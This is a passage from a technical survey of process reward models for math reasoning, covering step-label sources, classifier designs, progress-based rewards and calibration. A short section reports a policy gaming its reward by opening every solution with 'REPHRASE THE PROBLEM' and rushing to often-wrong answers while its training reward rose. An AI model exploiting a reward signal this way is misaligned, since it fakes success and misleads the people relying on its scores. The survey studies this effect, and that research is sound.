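The search experiments used Gemma 2 policies with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, fine-tuned on MATH. For each policy, Setlur and colleagues collected over 300,000 prefixes with estimated values and used them to fine-tune a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. They compared search guided by the effective reward with an ORM that reranked complete solutions. With best-of-4 provers, search was 8–10% more accurate and needed 1.5 to 5 times less computation to match the ORM's best-of-128 result.

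That comparison changes both the scores and the method, since one side searches and the other only reranks. Two other results keep the method the same and change only the scores. Search using value alone needed about eight times as much computation to match search using the effective reward. When PAVs only reranked complete solutions, they beat the ORM by about 4% for the 9-billion-parameter policy.

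The choice of prover mattered roughly as the theory predicts. For the 2-billion-parameter policy, a best-of-4 prover worked better than best-of-2 or best-of-32. When the three fine-tuned models served as provers for one another, the largest policy did better with the 9-billion-parameter prover than with itself as prover.

In reinforcement learning, Setlur and colleagues added progress to the final-answer reward. The 2-billion-parameter policy ended up 7% more accurate than with the final-answer reward alone, and it matched that baseline in a sixth of the training iterations. The 9-billion-parameter policy gained 6% and matched its baseline in a fifth of the iterations. Computation fell by a smaller factor than iterations did, because scoring every step takes a lot of computation. To reach the same accuracy, the smaller policy needed about 2.5 × 10¹⁸ operations with PAVs and 5.9 × 10¹⁸ without,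 a factor of 2.4. Training the PAVs also took roughly ten times as much computation as training an ORM.

Some direct evidence suggests that rewarding progress encourages exploration. Given 64 or more attempts per problem, the small policy trained only on final answers found a correct solution to fewer problems than it had before reinforcement learning, perhaps because its solutions had become too similar. The policy trained with PAVs did not show this decline.

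The smallest model was the best prover for both policies, even though both policies soon outperformed it during training. Setlur and colleagues also tried to make a stronger prover useful by giving it more credit for shorter completions. This worked less well than using the weak prover, apparently because the strong one ignored the steps in any prefix and wrote its own solution.

Using value as the step reward worked poorly. When each step was rewarded with its value under the original base policy, the training reward kept rising while test accuracy collapsed. With value under a strong prover, the policy learned to open every solution with the line "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM" and then rush to an answer, often a wrong one. For example, it answered 104,005 instead of 12,650 when asked how many four-person committees a club of 25 can form.

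The worked example shows how summing step values can reward padding. Restating the problem twice before step 1 gives values of 0.50, 0.50 and 0.75, which total 1.75, whereas going straight to step 1 gives 0.75. Total progress is +0.25 either way, so a policy rewarded for progress gains nothing from padding.

These experiments cover one family of fairly small models and one dataset. The method also leaves open how to pick a good prover automatically as the base policy improves. Researchers still use both targets. For example, *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) compares its step rewards with value and with the effective reward.

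### What theory says about progress as a reward

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that progress under any policy is a valid reward, in the sense that the policy with the highest total progress is also the one with the highest true reward. For written solutions, the reason is simple arithmetic. When one adds up progress over a complete solution, the intermediate values cancel:

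total progress = final outcome − Vμ(s₀).

The final outcome is 1 or 0, and Vμ(s₀) is the same for every solution to a given problem. In the worked example, the step scores of the solution that ends at y = 29/3 add up to +0.25 − 0.50 − 0.25 = −0.50, which is the outcome (0) minus Vμ(s₀) (0.50). Any correct solution would total +0.50. A policy can't raise its total score by making a mistake and then fixing it, because the loss and the later gain cancel.

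Total value has no such guarantee, as Jia and colleagues show with a small counterexample. It can be read as a choice between two methods of solving a problem. Method B always works if carried out well, but the policy used to measure value always fails with it. Method C works two thirds of the time at best, and half the time when that policy uses it.

| Choice | True success rate | Total value | Total progress |
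|---|---|---|---|
| B, carried out well | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| C, carried out well | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

Training on total value would favour C and lose a third of the achievable success rate, while training on total progress correctly favours B. But this result applies only to the total. At the first choice alone, B has a progress of 0 and C has 1/2, so a search that keeps the step with the most progress would wrongly choose C, just as a search that uses value would. The guarantee also doesn't cover how fast a policy learns, which Setlur and colleagues' choice of prover is meant to improve.

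The main theorem in the same paper gives a reason to doubt that step labels are necessary. Suppose a model learns from a fixed set of recorded attempts, and those attempts cover the situations that a better policy would encounter. Final outcomes alone are then enough, and the extra data needed, compared with having a reward for every step, is only a polynomial factor in the number of steps. The method fits step rewards whose sum matches each recorded outcome, then trains on them as if they were real.

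The coverage condition is hard for language models to meet. The theorem is most useful when many different routes pass through the same situation, as when a robot returns to the same position. A prefix contains everything written so far, so once two solutions differ, they share no later prefix. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that when a model's situation is its whole preceding text, covering the situations amounts to covering entire solutions. The result also doesn't extend to learners that gather their own data as they train. For that setting, *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that learning from outcomes alone can require exponentially more data than learning from step rewards.

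## Where step labels come from

A PRM learns any of these targets from labeled example steps. Developers usually get the labels by paying people to check the steps, by sampling completions, or by having another language model judge the reasoning. The same step can get different labels depending on the method.

### Human labels

Lightman and colleagues built PRM800K by having people mark each step of a solution as positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step is correct, reasonable in context and limited to calculations that are easy to verify. A positive step meets the same conditions and also moves the solution forward. Every other step is negative. Doubling the first equation in the worked example would be positive, restating it would be neutral, and the sign error would be negative. The neutral label lets developers decide later whether to count neutral steps as good or bad.

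The labellers could see the correct final answer, which helped them catch their own misunderstandings. They did not get a reference solution, because it might have biased them towards one method.

In the first phase of the project, labellers judged several alternatives for each step and could write their own if all were bad. This phase was slow and produced only about 5% of the labels, and many solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps. In the second phase, labellers read complete solutions and stopped at the first negative step. On the worked example, they would mark step 1 positive and step 2 negative, and never label step 3. Stopping there saves work. It also keeps the comparison with an ORM simple, because the only extra information the PRM gets about a wrong solution is the location of the first error.

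The full release has 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. After removing quality-control items and unfinished tasks, Lightman and colleagues trained on about 800,000 labels, covering 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Before the second phase, labellers had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions, so their labels could still contain a fair number of errors.

Labels on obvious mistakes teach a PRM little, so the PRM800K team looked for solutions that their current best PRM rated highly but whose final answer was wrong. The PRM must have scored at least one step wrongly in such a solution. They labelled in ten rounds, retraining the PRM between rounds. As a result, only 14.2% of the solutions in PRM800K reach the right answer, although 73.1% of the labelled steps are correct.

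Lightman and colleagues estimate that this kind of selection makes labelling 2.6 times as data-efficient as labelling random solutions. They based the estimate on a simulation in which their large PRM supplied the labels in place of people. A small PRM scored 1,000 solutions per problem, and 80% of each training set came from the wrong-answer solutions it scored highest, with the other 20% from the highest-scoring solutions that remained. The simulation left out the retraining between rounds, so the 2.6 figure does not directly measure what selection contributed to PRM800K. When the researchers tried adding the retraining, the process became unstable and the resulting PRMs were no better.

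### Monte Carlo labels

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the labellers with a language model they call a completer, which writes N completions from the end of each step. If k of them reach the right answer, the step can get either of two labels:

- soft label = k/N
- hard label = 1 if k is at least 1, and 0 otherwise

Suppose the completer solves the worked example in six of eight attempts after step 1, and in two of eight after the sign error.

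| Step | Right completions | Soft label | Hard label | Human label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: double the first equation | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 1 | positive |
| 2: subtract, with the sign error | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 1 | negative |
| 3: substitute and finish with y = 29/3 | none possible | 0 | 0 | not labelled |

The two completions that recover from the sign error are enough to give that step a positive hard label. The first 0 falls on step 3, the substitution, where the arithmetic is correct. A PRM trained on these labels would learn to accept the sign error and reject the substitution.

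Sampling more completions makes a wrong step more likely to get a positive hard label. If the prefix has value v, the chance of a positive label with N completions is 1 − (1 − v)ᴺ. With v = 0.25, a wrong step gets a positive label 68% of the time with four completions, 90% with eight and 99% with 16. The opposite mistake happens on hard problems, where a correct step that leaves the completer with a 5% chance of success gets a negative label 66% of the time with eight completions. More completions reduce this second error but increase the first, so no choice of N fixes both.

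Wang, Li and colleagues checked the labels against 160 GSM8K steps they had annotated by hand. With four completions from a 70-billion-parameter completer, 86% of the hard labels were right. As N grew, soft labels moved closer to the human annotations, but hard labels became less accurate, which the researchers attribute to false positives like the one above. Two older automatic methods, which compare each step with reference solutions, reached at most 75.6% accuracy.

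The 86% figure is probably too high for the dataset they released. They labeled its roughly 440,000 solutions using a 7-billion-parameter completer and eight completions per step. More than half of the solutions are to MATH problems, which are harder than GSM8K's. In their tests, labels were worse when the completer was smaller or had not trained on the test questions. The second result suggests that labels for unfamiliar problems will be less reliable. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) also describes Monte Carlo labels as highly sensitive to the policy that writes the completions, and highlights steps that are overestimated because the policy later corrects its own mistakes.

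Wang, Li and colleagues' PRM, trained on automatic labels, did better in best-of-N on MATH than one trained on PRM800K. They give two reasons: their dataset was four times as large, and PRM800K consists of GPT-4's solutions, which differ from those of the Llama models tested. Neither reason implies that the automatic labels were more accurate.

### Finding the first error by binary search

*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* introduced OmegaPRM, an algorithm that produces Monte Carlo labels with less computation by using binary search to find the first error in a solution. It starts with a solution whose final answer is wrong and samples completions from the midpoint. If any completion reaches the right answer, the algorithm treats the first half as correct and searches the second half; otherwise, it searches the first half. It keeps halving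 until it has isolated one step.

OmegaPRM splits each solution into about 16 pieces by length, ignoring sentence boundaries, and samples eight completions per test. Testing every piece would take 128 completions, while halving the search range four times takes 32. But the search has the same weakness as hard labels. In the worked example, a test after step 2 would find two right completions, so the search would move on to step 3.

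The algorithm also keeps every completion it samples. A completion with a wrong answer is itself a solution with an error somewhere, so it can be the next one to search. The stored completions form a tree in which many solutions share their opening steps. To choose among them, OmegaPRM computes

Q = 0.5^(1 − m) × 0.9^(length / 500),

where m is the share of right completions from the prefix and the length is in tokens. A wrong 500-token completion scores 0.76 if m = 0.75 and 0.54 if m = 0.25. The formula therefore favours mistakes that the policy usually avoids, an idea borrowed from Lightman and colleagues' convincing wrong answers. A separate bonus for rarely visited prefixes keeps the search from concentrating on a few branches.

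With the same computing budget, OmegaPRM produced 15 million labels and the step-by-step method produced 200,000, a 75-fold difference. Binary search over 16 pieces reduces the work only by a factor of four, so most of the gain presumably comes from reusing completions. Labels from one tree overlap heavily, so 75 times as many are unlikely to be 75 times as useful. The researchers trained on a random sample of 1.5 million labels.

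The OmegaPRM paper tests its PRM by weighting each of 64 sampled solutions by its PRM score and taking a vote on the final answer. With a Gemini Pro policy on 500 MATH problems, accuracy was 69.4%, compared with 67.6% for a PRM trained on PRM800K and 67.2% for unweighted voting. The abstract reports a rise from 51% to 69.4%, but unweighted voting accounts for most of it. OmegaPRM's labels also came from Gemini's own solutions, so its PRM, unlike the one trained on PRM800K, was tested on text similar to its training data.

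### Language models as judges

An LLM judge labels steps by reading them, which Monte Carlo labelling never does, and it needs no answer key. Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct a problem and a solution divided into numbered paragraphs. They prompted it to analyse each paragraph in order, recalculating where useful, and to stop at the first error. In the worked example, a competent judge would recompute 50 − 49 and reject step 2, however often the policy recovers from it. The judge labels a ten-step solution with one written critique, whereas Monte Carlo labelling with eight completions per step takes 80 completions.

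The labels can only be as accurate as the judge. On the Omni-MATH part of ProcessBench, the same model passed 90.9% of the correct solutions but located 36.6% of the errors. Many solutions to hard problems that it labels fully correct must therefore contain mistakes.

### Comparing the three sources

The previous section gave the average results of Zhang and colleagues' comparison. The table adds F1 scores on an easy and a hard part of ProcessBench, and results for a PRM trained on the original Math-Shepherd data.

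| Source of labels | Training examples | Best-of-8 | ProcessBench average | GSM8K | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 | 62.5 | 13.7 |
| Monte Carlo (new data) | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 | 74.0 | 19.4 |
| LLM judge (same new data) | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 | 60.9 | 39.4 |
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 | 68.2 | 50.7 |

Only the two middle rows use the same solutions, so only they form a controlled comparison. The PRM trained on the judge's labels scored 6.4 points higher on average but 13 points lower on GSM8K. On OlympiadBench, the Monte Carlo PRM located 12.7% of the errors and passed only 41.3% of the correct solutions, while the judge-trained PRM located 24.7% and passed 97.1%. The false alarms are consistent with the earlier calculation. When a policy rarely solves a problem, all eight completions often fail even after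 a correct step, and the PRM learns to reject good reasoning.

Training on PRM800K gave the best error detection with the fewest examples, even on olympiad problems, although the dataset covers only MATH. This is strong evidence that the dataset is good, but weaker evidence that human labels are better, because Lightman and colleagues also selected convincing wrong answers, which neither of the other methods did here, and a different model wrote the solutions. Separating these effects would require human labels on the same 860,000 solutions, which is unlikely to be funded.

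### Consensus filtering

Zhang and colleagues then combined the two automatic methods. They kept a solution only if the judge and the Monte Carlo hard labels agreed on where its first error was. This filter would drop the worked example, because the judge would place the first error at step 2 and the hard labels would place it at step 3.

The filter kept about 350,000 of the 860,000 examples, or 40%. Training on them gave a ProcessBench F1 of 46.3, well above the 40.1 from all the Monte Carlo labels but no better than the 46.5 from the judge's labels. Best-of-8 accuracy barely changed (65.7%). The filter reduces the compute needed for training but not for labelling, because both methods still have to label all 860,000 examples first.

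Filtering had a much larger effect in a second experiment, which cut 3 million examples to 1.5 million. Zhang and colleagues trained PRMs on both kinds of Monte Carlo label.

| ProcessBench F1 | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Soft labels | 40.2 | 49.3 |
| Hard labels | 40.2 | 66.5 |

They suggest that the labels were so noisy before filtering that the choice between hard and soft made no difference. After filtering, the first wrong step in a solution is labelled 0 under both schemes, because the completions and the judge agree that the solution failed there. The schemes differ only on correct steps, where hard labels are always 1 and soft labels range from 1/8 to 1, depending on how hard the problem is for the policy. A PRM that learns to score a correct step at 1/8 will flag it as an error if the cut-off is 0.5. Soft labels also vary a good deal by chance because each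 is based on only eight completions.

Zhang and colleagues tested stricter hard labels without a judge by raising the number of the eight completions that must succeed. They tried every threshold on the unfiltered data, and stricter rules generally did worse. When the rule required all eight to succeed, the F1 score fell from 40.2 to 29.5. A strict rule catches more recoverable errors, and requiring more than two successes would correct the label on step 2 of the worked example. But strict rules also reject correct steps on problems that the policy often fails to solve.

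Other studies have not found an advantage for hard labels. Wang, Li and colleagues found that PRMs trained on soft and hard labels performed about equally well. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* reports that a PRM trained on soft labels classified 70.1% of steps correctly, against 63.3% with hard labels, though the test set was small and no judge filtered the data. Hard labels seem to have an advantage only when the data excludes solutions where success and correctness don't match.

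### Labels without completions

Step labels can also cover only part of the training data. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* trains on a mixture of solutions with step labels and solutions with only a final-answer label. One of its baselines supplies the missing step labels from the PRM's own predictions, treating a step as correct if it scores at least 0.9 and as wrong if it scores at most 0.1.

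Contrastive pointwise mutual information (CPMI) keeps the answer key but does away with the completions. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* has a language model compute the probability of the right answer with and without a given step, and does the same for several wrong answers. For a problem q, a step x, the right answer A and M wrong answers B₁, …, B_M, the score is

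[log p(A | q, x) − log p(A | q)] − (1/M) Σₘ [log p(Bₘ | q, x) − log p(Bₘ | q)].

A good step makes the right answer more likely relative to the wrong ones. Suppose that, given only the problem in the worked example, the model assigns a probability of 0.20 to the right answer and 0.05 to the wrong answer x = −1, y = 29/3. Including the step with the sign error changes these to 0.10 and 0.40. With this one wrong answer, the score is

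log(0.10/0.20) − log(0.40/0.05) = −0.69 − 2.08 = −2.77.

The step gets a low score even if some completions would have recovered from it. In practice, the model itself generates the four wrong answers that the method uses. If the model keeps answering correctly, a program makes wrong answers by changing a sign or an operator. The method averages the score over four wordings of the prompt and rescales it to between 0 and 1.

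The researchers used an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to label 80,000 Math-Shepherd solutions twice, once with CPMI and once with Monte Carlo estimates from eight completions per step. On a sample of 10,000, CPMI took 84% less time and generated 98% fewer tokens than Monte Carlo. PRMs with 4 billion parameters averaged 34.6 on ProcessBench when trained on the CPMI labels and 27.7 when trained on the Monte Carlo labels. Labels based on Setlur and colleagues' effective reward did slightly better, at 36.6, but took about seven times as long to compute as the CPMI labels.

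CPMI scores are noisy at the start of a solution, when the model is still far from an answer. Using a Monte Carlo label for the first step and CPMI for the rest raised the average score to 36.8 and took 70% less time than Monte Carlo labelling. A control with random labels after the first step scored 18.7, so the result cannot be due to the Monte Carlo label alone.

The wrong answers were essential. The researchers measured how often a PRM scores a correct step above an incorrect one, where guessing gives 0.5. The figure was 0.765 with the full formula, 0.725 with only the wrong-answer term, and 0.419, worse than guessing, with only the right-answer term. So the simplest version of the idea, rewarding any step that makes the right answer more likely, did not work.

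All of these F1 scores are low by the standards of the Qwen comparison, although the models and data differ too much to compare the scores directly. The experiments cover one small PRM and 80,000 solutions, so it isn't known whether CPMI keeps its lead with more data or larger models.

### Labels without an answer key

Gadetsky and colleagues removed the need for an answer key as well. Their unsupervised PRM (uPRM) learns from the probabilities that a language model assigns to "+" (correct) and "−" (incorrect) after each step. To test whether step j is the first error, the method puts a "+" after every earlier step and a "−" after step j, then multiplies the model's probabilities for those symbols. The table shows this calculation for the worked example, using invented probabilities.

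| Proposed first error | Symbols | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | − | 0.10 |
| Step 2 | + − | 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.54 |
| Step 3 | + + − | 0.90 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.18 |
| None | + + + | 0.90 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.18 |

Choosing the highest score would correctly select step 2. Used on one solution at a time, this method is a form of LLM judge. uPRM extends this by placing about 13 solutions one after another in a single prompt and scoring all their proposed errors together. The symbols on earlier solutions then serve as examples when the model assigns probabilities to later ones. A PRM built on the same model proposes the error positions, and reinforcement learning rewards it for proposals with a high joint score.

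Because language models tend to continue patterns, the joint score can also be high when every solution has the same label, such as an error in the first step or no error at all. Gadetsky and colleagues subtract a penalty when more than roughly three quarters of the proposals in a batch fall into those two categories.

They trained uPRM from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the solutions in PRM800K, without the labels. Training took about 5.5 hours on eight H200 GPUs, compared with 4.25 hours for a supervised PRM on the same data. The next table compares uPRM's ProcessBench F1 scores with those of its base model judging one solution at a time.

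| | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model as judge | 49.8 | 42.8 | 29.4 | 26.6 |
| uPRM | 58.3 | 52.6 | 42.7 | 39.8 |

The gains are largest on the hardest problems. In best-of-8 on three benchmarks, uPRM averaged 60.1%, about the same as a supervised PRM with the same design (60.0%). This is weak evidence that labels are unnecessary, because all ten PRMs that Gadetsky and colleagues trained or borrowed for the comparison scored between 60.0% and 60.8%. The ten include Math-Shepherd's PRM and Zhang and colleagues' PRM, which is much better at detecting errors, so the test shows little about label quality.

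On ProcessBench, uPRM averages 48.4, compared with 56.5 for the PRM that Zhang and colleagues trained on PRM800K's human labels. Their base model was smaller but specialised in mathematics, so the gap is only a rough estimate of how much the labels help. The uPRM experiment also benefited indirectly from human work, because Lightman and colleagues had used an answer key and PRMs trained on human labels to pick most of the solutions in PRM800K. A fully unsupervised pipeline would need to find informative mistakes without that help.

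## Classifiers that score all steps in one pass

The simplest PRM to train on these labels is a classifier, also called a discriminative PRM. It reads the problem and solution once and outputs a number for each step, without generating any text. Most of the PRMs discussed so far work this way.

### From text to scores

A program joins the problem and the steps into one text and records where each step ends, either at the step's last token or at a special marker after it. The language model then runs the whole text through its layers once, which is called a forward pass. This produces a hidden state for each token, a list of numbers (often thousands) that encodes the token and the text before it. An output layer converts the hidden state at the end of each step into a score.

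On the first version of the worked example, one pass might give scores of 0.97, 0.10 and 0.06. These language models process text only from left to right, so the score for step 2 is the same whether or not step 3 follows it. A single pass can therefore replace a separate pass for each prefix, but a later step cannot make an earlier score more accurate. The survey by Zheng and colleagues describes an exception, BiPRM, which adds a second pass from right to left.

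### Two output designs

Lightman and colleagues kept the language model's ordinary output layer, which gives a probability to every token in the vocabulary. They trained the model to predict one positive, negative or neutral label token after each step. This is next-token prediction, so it needs no special training software. The step's score is the probability of a positive label, and they counted neutral as positive.

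Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning*, use two labels, "+" and "−". They take the model's raw outputs for these tokens, ℓ₊ and ℓ₋, ignore the rest of the vocabulary, and compute

score = exp(ℓ₊) / (exp(ℓ₊) + exp(ℓ₋)).

If the raw outputs after step 2 are 1.0 for "+" and 3.2 for "−", the score is 0.10.

Zhang and colleagues replaced the vocabulary layer of their Qwen2.5-Math-PRM models with two small linear layers that together output a single number, z. In the usual formulation, the sigmoid function 1/(1 + exp(−z)) converts z into a score between 0 and 1.

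The designs are mathematically close, because the two-token formula is a sigmoid of the difference ℓ₊ − ℓ₋ (here −2.2). The main difference is that the vocabulary layer has already learned how people use symbols like "+", while the new layers have to learn everything from the step labels.

### The loss for one step

Let r be the score and y the label. Developers usually train on hard labels with binary cross-entropy and on soft labels with squared error:

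- binary cross-entropy = −y log r − (1 − y) log(1 − r)
- squared error = (r − y)²

The table shows the loss for step 2, which contains the sign error and scores 0.10 under the PRM. The three labels are the ones different sources gave this step in the previous section.

| Label for step 2 | Loss | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Human label, 0 | −log 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Hard Monte Carlo label, 1 | −log 0.10 | 2.30 |
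| Soft Monte Carlo label, 0.25 | (0.10 − 0.25)² | 0.02 |

With the hard Monte Carlo label, training pushes strongly towards accepting the error. The soft label pushes the same way, but weakly.

A classifier trained with squared error can also be slow to correct a confident mistake. Suppose the score r is 0.01 and the label y is 1. The gradient with respect to z, which determines how strongly training changes z, has a size of |r − y| = 0.99 under cross-entropy. Under squared error, it is 2|r − y| × r(1 − r), or about 0.02.

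### Choices in training

Zhang and colleagues deleted every step after the first one labelled 0. They reasoned that the validity of later steps no longer matters and that labels on those steps could confuse the model. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) describes this as typical. In the worked example, the loss then covers only steps 1 and 2, which avoids the question of how to label step 3. But the model is not trained to score steps after a first error, and PRMBench uses those scores, although ProcessBench does not.

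Deleting the steps after the first error skews the labels further towards positive. A solution whose first error is at step 6, for example, supplies five positive labels and one negative. On PRM800K's labels, a classifier that accepted every step would be right 73.1% of the time. Lightman and colleagues found that their large PRM was slightly biased towards positive labels, so when they used it to label data for smaller models, they counted a step as wrong if the probability of a negative label was above 20%.

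Developers usually start from a model that is good at mathematics. Zhang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct, and Lightman and colleagues first trained GPT-4 further on about 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text. A stronger base seems to help only when the labels are good. With PRM800K's human labels, a PRM built on the older mathematics model Llemma scores 38.4 on ProcessBench, and one built on Qwen2.5-Math scores 56.5. With Math-Shepherd's noisier labels, the original PRM, built on a general Mistral model, scores 31.5, and one built on Qwen2.5-Math scores 28.9. The training recipes also differed, so these comparisons are only suggestive.

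Moving from writing text to classifying steps is a large change for a language model, and Lightman and colleagues found that low learning rates were important for stable training. They trained on the data twice, which helped with smaller datasets and made less difference with larger ones. Zhu and colleagues instead kept most of the model's weights fixed and used LoRA, which trains small additions to them.

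### What one pass can and cannot do

A classifier scores a ten-step solution in one pass, using roughly the compute needed to read it, while a judge that writes a critique needs a further pass for every token it writes. The classifier's score is also graded, so a developer can use it to rank candidates or adjust the cut-off to suit the task, for example to flag doubtful steps for a person to check.

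However, the classifier cannot write down intermediate results when it checks a step. To reject step 2, it must compute 50 − 49 within its layers. That is easy, but a long multiplication or an argument with many cases may not be. The classifier also gives no reason for a low score, so the reader cannot tell whether the step contains a real sign error or the model misread unusual notation.

Zhang and colleagues' ProcessBench results are consistent with both sides of this trade-off. Their 7-billion-parameter classifier scored 73.5, ahead of GPT-4o (61.9) and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct (61.2) used as judges. OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons at length before answering, scored 87.9. V and colleagues add that classifiers take little compute to run but tend to cover a narrow range of subjects.

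### Qwen2.5-Math-PRM as a reference point

Zhang and colleagues released Qwen2.5-Math-PRM in early 2025. They trained it with cross-entropy on hard labels that a judge model had filtered. It averages 73.5 on ProcessBench with 7 billion parameters and 78.3 with 72 billion.

The larger model does better because it finds more errors. On Omni-MATH, it locates 64.8% of them, compared with 55.2% for the smaller model, but it accepts fewer of the correct solutions (78.8% compared with 83.0%). The pattern is the same on MATH and OlympiadBench.

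Both models still miss many errors in solutions that end in the right answer. ProcessBench has 521 such flawed solutions, and the models locate the error in about 56% and 66% of them, compared with 33% for the Qwen PRM trained only on PRM800K. The smaller model also did slightly worse than majority voting when choosing among eight solutions from a stronger, 72-billion-parameter policy, averaging 69.9% across seven benchmarks against 70.2%. The larger PRM averaged 70.7%.

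These models have served as baselines for an unusually long time. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) lists the same two ProcessBench scores for comparison, and *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) still calls the smaller version state of the art. PathFinder-PRM appears to be the strongest later classifier. It scores 69.5 on ProcessBench, below the Qwen model of the same size, but beats that model on PRMBench by 67.7 to 65.5.

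### Adding error types

Pala, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards*, built PathFinder-PRM, which identifies the kind of error in a step before scoring it. A first pass predicts two labels: whether the step contains a mathematical error, such as a wrong calculation, and whether it conflicts with the problem or earlier steps. The sign error in the worked example would be a mathematical error. A program adds the labels to the text, and a second pass predicts whether the step is correct overall. This takes two passes per step, or 20 for a ten-step solution, so PathFinder-PRM loses much of a classifier's speed.

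The training data has about 400,000 solutions, 345,000 of them from PRM800K. A reasoning model labeled the error types in steps that people had marked as wrong, and Pala and colleagues discarded cases where it found no error. They treated PRM800K's neutral steps as free of errors but not correct overall, because those steps do not advance the solution.

The next table gives ProcessBench F1 scores for PRMs that all started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. "Plain" means a classifier without the paper's added technique.

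| PRM | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 82.4 | 77.6 | 67.5 | 66.3 | 73.5 |
| PathFinder-PRM, all data | 77.9 | 75.3 | 65.0 | 59.7 | 69.5 |
| Plain, same data | 73.9 | 72.6 | 63.9 | 59.9 | 67.6 |
| PathFinder-PRM, PRM800K only | 74.1 | 71.3 | 58.7 | 56.6 | 65.2 |
| Plain, PRM800K (Pala and colleagues) | 71.4 | 71.1 | 59.2 | 58.0 | 64.9 |
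| RetrievalPRM, PRM800K | 74.6 | 71.1 | 60.2 | 57.3 | 65.8 |
| Plain, PRM800K (Zhu and colleagues) | 65.6 | 67.5 | 55.8 | 50.9 | 59.9 |
| Plain, PRM800K (Zhang and colleagues) | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

Predicting error types first adds 1.9 points with all the data but only 0.3 with PRM800K alone. Scores for the three plain classifiers trained on PRM800K vary much more, from 56.5 to 64.9, even though the classifiers share a base model and a source of labels. The lowest-scoring one has new output layers, while the other two kept the vocabulary layer. That might explain part of the gap, but the teams also prepared the data differently and may have chosen cut-offs differently.

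On the simplicity part of PRMBench, which covers redundant and circular steps, PathFinder-PRM scores 58.9 and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scores 52.1. The plain classifier trained on the same data as PathFinder-PRM scores 62.1, so the advantage over Qwen probably comes from giving neutral steps lower labels, which teaches the model to penalise steps that add nothing.

### Adding retrieved examples

Zhu and colleagues' RetrievalPRM looks up similar problems and places them, with their labelled solutions, before the problem it is checking. It then searches solutions to similar problems for steps that resemble the current one and adds those too. It measures similarity by converting each text into a vector with Sentence-BERT and comparing the vectors. Each step needs its own pass because it has its own set of reference steps.

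Retrieval raised the average F1 from 59.9 to 65.8. Retrieving only similar problems gave 65.0 and retrieving only similar steps gave 63.0, so most of the benefit comes from the problems.

Zhu and colleagues present retrieval as a remedy for unfamiliar problems and stress their lead over other PRMs on Omni-MATH, but their largest gain over their own plain classifier is on GSM8K (9.0 points, compared with 6.4 on Omni-MATH). The lookup collection includes GSM8K problems from Math-Shepherd, while the training data came only from MATH, so retrieval may help most when the collection contains close matches. They acknowledge that their collection is small and that similar wording does not guarantee similar mathematics. For instance, p may stand for a prime in one problem and a probability in another.

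### Calibration

Scores are calibrated if they match how often cases turn out well, so that 80% of the cases scored at 0.8 do. Calibration matters when a program uses the score as a probability. It isn't needed for choosing between solutions, because squaring every solution's score would break calibration but leave the ranking unchanged.

Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, tested whether PRM scores match value, which they estimated by sampling completions from each prefix. Their main measure was expected calibration error (ECE), which groups predictions with similar scores and averages the gap between each group's mean score and its actual success rate, weighting larger groups more. If a PRM scores every prefix at 0.9 and 40% of them succeed, the ECE is 0.5.

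Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B consistently overestimated the policy's chance of reaching a correct answer, especially on AIME, a hard American math competition. This is partly because it was trained to judge whether each step is correct, not to predict that chance. It also has no input that identifies the policy, so it cannot adjust its scores for a weaker one.

To correct the scores, Park and colleagues replaced the output layer with one that predicts several quantiles of the value, such as the 10%, 50% and 90% levels. They trained only this layer, on completions for 500 MATH problems. For a quantile β, a predicted value r and a measured value p, the loss is

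β × max(0, p − r) + (1 − β) × max(0, r − p).

At β = 0.1, the loss is 0.18 for overestimating by 0.2 and 0.02 for underestimating by the same amount. The model therefore learns to make a cautious prediction, which the true value should exceed about 90% of the time. The table shows the ECE before and after this training, calculated from the predictions at the 50% level.

| Policy | MATH subset, before | After | AIME, before | After |
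|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.279 | 0.094 | 0.236 | 0.004 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.098 | 0.086 | 0.355 | 0.098 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.110 | 0.086 | 0.508 | 0.069 |

Predicting zero every time would do just as well as the 0.004 result, because that policy solves about 0.4% of AIME problems. The improvement for the DeepSeek model is more meaningful. Simpler corrections, such as temperature scaling, adjust all scores by the same rule. They often helped when a PRM overestimated everything, but typically failed on AIME.

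Park and colleagues used the calibrated scores to decide how many solutions to sample. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, reaching at least one success with probability C takes about

N = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p)

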